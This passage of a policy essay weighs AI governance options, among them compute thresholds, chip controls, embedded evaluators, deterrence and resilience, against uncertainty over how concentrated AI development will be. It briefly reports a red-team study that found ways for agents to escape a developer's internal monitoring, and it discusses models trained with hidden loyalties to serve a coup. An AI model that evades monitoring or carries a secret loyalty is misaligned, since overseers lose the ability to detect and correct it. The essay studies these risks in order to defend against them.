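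Inference is a harder problem, because a model can give better answers if it spends longer on them. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

log₁₀(effective training compute) = log₁₀(actual training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(increase in inference)

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below all the thresholds. With 10,000 times the usual inference, the formula gives 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. The studies behind the 0.7 support values from 0.5 to 1, which would put the result between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸.

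Nobody would pay for this much inference on every question. If an ordinary answer costs a cent, one that uses 10,000 times the inference costs $100. That is far too much for a recipe, but a low price for finding a flaw in a bank's software. Ord also noted that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of extra inference, though in early 2025 the laboratories were quickly raising that limit.

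Counting inference toward the threshold is awkward because the same model would be above it for one customer and below it for another. In Ord's terms, the law would shift from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

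Ord expected heavy use of inference to change AI's form as well. Open-weight models would matter less because each user would pay for the extra computing. Companies could also spread the work over many data centers instead of building enormous ones. Neither change was obvious by late 2026, since the largest data centers were still growing and a long run with an open-weight model could cost little more than a dollar.

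Ord also considered developers who use extra inference inside the laboratory. A developer can have a model reason at length, train the next version to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way and beat an earlier champion program 100 games to none after 72 hours of training. Ord worried that a company could make its best model much more capable without telling anyone, because he read the EU's duties as starting only at deployment. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The Commission would still have to find out that they exist.

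Another approach is to regulate inference, the running of models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial service at a major provider. One proposal would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. But Ansari found nothing adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. People who retrain an open model can also strip out any controls inside it, though a hosting platform's own controls may survive. Rules of this kind depend on there being few hosts instead of few developers. This is still a bet on what form AI will take, though a better one in 2026, when five companies own 71% of AI compute.

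Most defenders of thresholds reply that thresholds are only a first filter. Ansari accepts them as that, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. The EU's research arm has studied other criteria, such as test results and how many people a model reaches, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The reply is fair as long as the filter's mistakes are mostly harmless models that it flags, because nobody will test a dangerous model that it misses.

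### Chip export controls

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and track their locations. The aim is to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting AI that could help them make a virus or attack a power grid.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the comparison with uranium fails. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. The computing power needed for a given AI capability does keep falling, and Toner says the requirement often drops from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years.

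She therefore distinguishes two goals. A *frontier target* concerns the most capable systems at any given time, and a *fixed-capability target* concerns one level of ability, such as enough to guide a novice through making smallpox. Chip controls are hopeless for a fixed-capability target because they cannot stop somebody from putting eight graphics cards in a basement, but they are a much more realistic way to limit how many organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips.

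It would help if governments said whether export controls are meant to keep a level of AI capability out of China or to limit how much AI China can run. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". Chinese data centres are far smaller than the largest American ones, yet Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. The controls gained little time if the goal was to keep out capability, but they may have done rather well if it was to limit how much AI China can run, though they are only one reason for the difference in hardware.

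Defenders can accept that models will spread and still want the controls, because a country that steals or downloads an excellent model needs chips to run a million copies of it. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might therefore be unable to compete with the United States even if it had the same models.

The controls would fail more completely if AI stopped needing large clusters. The extreme case is Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, trained on one gaming card. A milder case is training across many small sites, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out is well suited to reinforcement learning because the machines need to exchange fewer updates. A government would then have the problem the Commerce Department had in 2000, when it licensed single computers while buyers linked ordinary ones together.

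### Evaluators inside laboratories

Outside experts can learn more about a model if they work where the developer builds it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations and can request delays in publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators across the industry and for an antitrust exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026).

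This plan suits a world where the most dangerous models never leave the laboratory, so testing before release is useless. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) gives an example of what insiders can find. Two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models.

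Placing evaluators inside AI companies requires a laboratory where they can work and a developer willing to admit them. At six evaluators per company, five companies would need thirty people, but a thousand firms running modified open models would need six thousand. The firms that most needed evaluation would also be the least likely to agree to it.

Supporters could answer that evaluators are still useful after AI spreads, because the leading laboratories usually reach an ability first. Evaluations there can show what open-weight models may be able to do a few months later. I find this the better argument for the plan, but it makes prompt publication important. If open models are four months behind, a report that comes out two months late gives two months' warning instead of four.

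### Deterrence aimed at data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* has a separate plan for rivalry between great powers, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that fears a rival's superintelligence project would threaten to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither should dare to race for sole possession of superintelligence.

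Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China expects a superintelligent AI held only by the United States to strip it of nearly all its power (70%).
- China therefore carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these figures gives about 25%. The third premise depends partly on form, since the United States might carry on in buried data centres or spread its training over many sites. If that possibility lowered the third figure to 30%, the product would fall to about 13%.

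Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the leading projects need billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Protecting them would take so much time and effort that the project would become less competitive. They also expect a country to need months or years to get from fully automated research to superintelligence, which would give its rivals time to act. They hope threats will lead to agreed inspections, which would matter more as AI became less centralised.

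The reply is strong for the physical form AI has in 2026. But if a gigawatt were spread over twenty sites at 50 megawatts each, an attacker would have to hit many more targets, some of them doing ordinary commercial work, and would risk a wider war. The threat also has to work before the dangerous model exists, because bombing the place where a company trained a model does nothing to the copies already running elsewhere.

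Even when inspectors can see a building, they may not know what goes on inside it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear work has distinctive facilities, while military and civilian AI are often identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to pry into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. That plan also requires a small number of suppliers.

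Deterrence can even work against the other plans designed for a few developers. Delaney notes that someone who favours deterrence might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of computer security so that rivals can see what they are doing. Those security gaps would also make it easier to steal a model's weights, and anyone could end up with the stolen model.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) starts from the opposite expectation. It argues that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and that costs will keep falling, so governments cannot restrict AI to a few trusted actors for long. It favors *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from accidents and attacks, whoever causes them.

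Their main example is computer security. After the worms of the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not respond by restricting computers. For biology, the same approach means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because a terrorist with excellent instructions still has to obtain the ingredients.

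They also think restricting AI creates its own dangers. If thousands of products rely on one approved model, a flaw in it affects them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s. A society that has relied on keeping AI scarce will also be unprepared when someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train.

The plan has held up fairly well in computer security so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. But many hospitals, schools and small firms don't follow good practice. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that resilience requires many agencies and organisations to work together, and that the US government isn't known for doing this well. A government can order a restriction on five companies much more easily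 than it can organise that cooperation.

If AI turns out to be concentrated, much of the spending on resilience will still be useful, but it may miss the main threat. Patched software and vaccine stockpiles offer limited protection against a single system that can invent new kinds of attack faster than anyone can study them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that two other resilience measures, promoting competition and releasing open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course.

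The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the wider outlook, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that progress has strict speed limits. These objections weaken the case for resilience less than they seem to. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. The important disagreement is whether defenders will have enough time.

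### The lag as time to adapt

Toner accepts that dangerous abilities will spread but wants to use the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. During it, governments could help power companies rework their security, and software firms could use the best models to find flaws before attackers have comparable ones. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm from whatever does spread.

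The buffer has two parts, the warning before a leading model gains the ability and the lag before others get it. Defenders remain exposed for

time to prepare − (warning + lag)

Suppose a hospital group needs twelve months to replace its old systems, experts see the danger three months before a leading model has the ability, and open models gain it six months after the leading model. The hospitals then have nine months of warning and are exposed for three months. Either a longer lag or an earlier forecast could close the gap, and Toner supports both. She favours limited delays in releasing new abilities, but not withholding them forever.

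In 2025, Toner described lags of months or years. The lag measured since then in computer security is six or seven months, which is at the short end of that range and much shorter than many organisations take to replace their equipment. Toner warned that buffers might be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models people had already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no lag.

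Toner's plan also depends on a particular form of AI. A few developers must be clearly ahead, so that others can see what is coming, and followers must catch up later. If a cheap breakthrough reached everyone at once, there would be nothing to observe in advance. If the leaders kept their best models secret, only they could use the buffer. She says her argument is about misuse by people and doesn't cover AI systems that escape control.

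### Seizure of power

Preparing for the spread of AI can distract from what the few people who control the strongest systems might do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. AI that can do their jobs would remove this obstacle.

They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI developer could train a model with a secret loyalty that persists after armies and ministries adopt the model. Or a small group could have sole access to unmatched abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking.

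Ordinary resilience does little to reduce these dangers. *AI as Normal Technology* objects to concentration, but its case against nonproliferation focuses more on shared flaws and lost competition than on a coup. Licensing only a few developers could make the danger worse by removing rivals who might resist. Even a country with a thousand hosts could be vulnerable if they all ran copies of a model with the same hidden loyalty.

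Among other remedies, Davidson and colleagues propose training models to refuse to help with a coup whoever gives the order, auditing them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful abilities. The last of these makes misuse harder to prevent. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, expects the main threat from AGI to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to weapons of mass destruction. Sharing an ability among the courts, the legislature and several companies is a compromise between giving it to one office and publishing it, but each extra holder increases the risk of theft.

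### When a better forecast matters

Simple arithmetic can help a government that must choose between two plans for the next five years without knowing whether AI development will stay concentrated. The losses below are invented.

| | Development concentrated | Development spread out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan for a few developers | 2 | 10 |
| Resilience plan | 6 | 4 |

If the probability of concentration is *p*, the expected loss from the plan for a few developers is 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 8*p*. For the resilience plan it is 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. They are equal when

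10 − 8*p* = 4 + 2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6

The government should choose resilience if the chance of concentrated development is below 60%, and the plan for a few developers if it is above 60%. In the earlier invented example, faster progress raised that chance from 46% to 62%. This changes which plan is better, but switching reduces the expected loss only from 5.24 to 5.04.

A forecast is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. A government that starts at 50% will choose resilience, with an expected loss of 5. Suppose a study is equally likely to move its estimate to 30% or to 70%. The government would keep its plan at 30% but switch at 70%, lowering its expected loss from 5.4 to 4.4. Since it would switch half the time, the study would reduce expected loss by 0.5 on average. A study that could only move the estimate to 45% or 55% would have no value for this decision, however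 accurate it was, because the government would keep its plan either way.

A mixed plan that costs 5 in either world has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 50% and 62.5%, the range in which a government is least sure what to do. Outside that range, committing to one form of AI has a lower expected cost than hedging.

The example leaves out a great deal. The spread of AI is a matter of degree, and a government's own policy can change it. Development could be concentrated while the hosting of models was not, and then a compute threshold might work but a rule for cloud companies might fail. If one of the possible losses is a permanent dictatorship or the death of most people, the result depends on how large a number someone assigns to that loss.

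### Measures that work in either world

Writers who disagree about the form of AI recommend some of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor list policies they expect to help whatever happens, including whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Delaney, who writes about superintelligence and war, recommends research on alignment and on ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement.

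Whistleblower protection is useful whether AI has a few developers or many. If there are a few secretive developers, an employee may be the only person able to report a hidden loyalty or an undisclosed model. If there are many, inspectors can't visit them all, so staff reports are again one of the few sources of information. DNA screening also works in both cases, because it doesn't depend on where the customer's instructions came from. Alignment research helps most where the developer keeps control of the model, but it also helps with open models, because many of their owners will leave the alignment training unchanged.

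Some of these policies are not strictly "no regret", since early warning systems use money and officials' time that could go to other work. But the losses from being wrong about form are small, which is what a government near the 60% line needs.

### Indicators for a change of plan

A government can also start with one plan and change later. In the example, suppose that half of each loss falls before the form becomes clear, and that switching adds 1 to the loss. At a 60% chance of concentration, the expected loss is then 4.4 if the government starts with the plan for a few developers and 4.6 if it starts with resilience, compared with 5.2 for either plan without a switch. Switching is only possible if the first plan doesn't rule out the second, so encouraging developers to publish their weights is a poor first step.

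Choosing the triggers in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. The numbers in the third column are examples, and a government would have to set its own.

| Indicator | Latest evidence | Possible trigger | Change of plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lag of open-weight models in computer security | Six to seven months | Less than three months | Stop counting on delay and pay for urgent repairs directly |
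| Gap between a developer's internal and public models | Unknown | More than six months | Require disclosure, and put evaluators and checks on insiders in place |
| Lag of models that fit on a gaming card | 12 to 15 months | Less than six months | Stop using chip controls against small groups |
| Training over the public internet | In November 2024, a score of 100 against the frontier's 137 | Within a year of the frontier | Stop relying on inspecting or threatening large sites |
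| Share of AI compute owned by five companies | 71% | Less than 50% | Look beyond cloud companies for ways to check users |

Because the estimates are noisy, a government that reacted to every new figure might reverse its policy twice a year. It shouldn't act on a single reading; it could wait for two in a row, or for two different tests to agree. The most important number missing from the table is the gap inside the laboratories, and embedded evaluators are best placed to supply it.

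Waiting is also risky because laws change slowly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Suppose a new rule takes two years and open models are six months behind the leading ones. If legislators start only when the dangerous ability appears, the rule will arrive eighteen months after open models have it. Legislators could shorten the delay by agreeing on the second plan before they need it, and by letting an agency change both the threshold and what it measures. In the 1990s, American export officials could raise their limit but had no authority to change the unit it was measured in.
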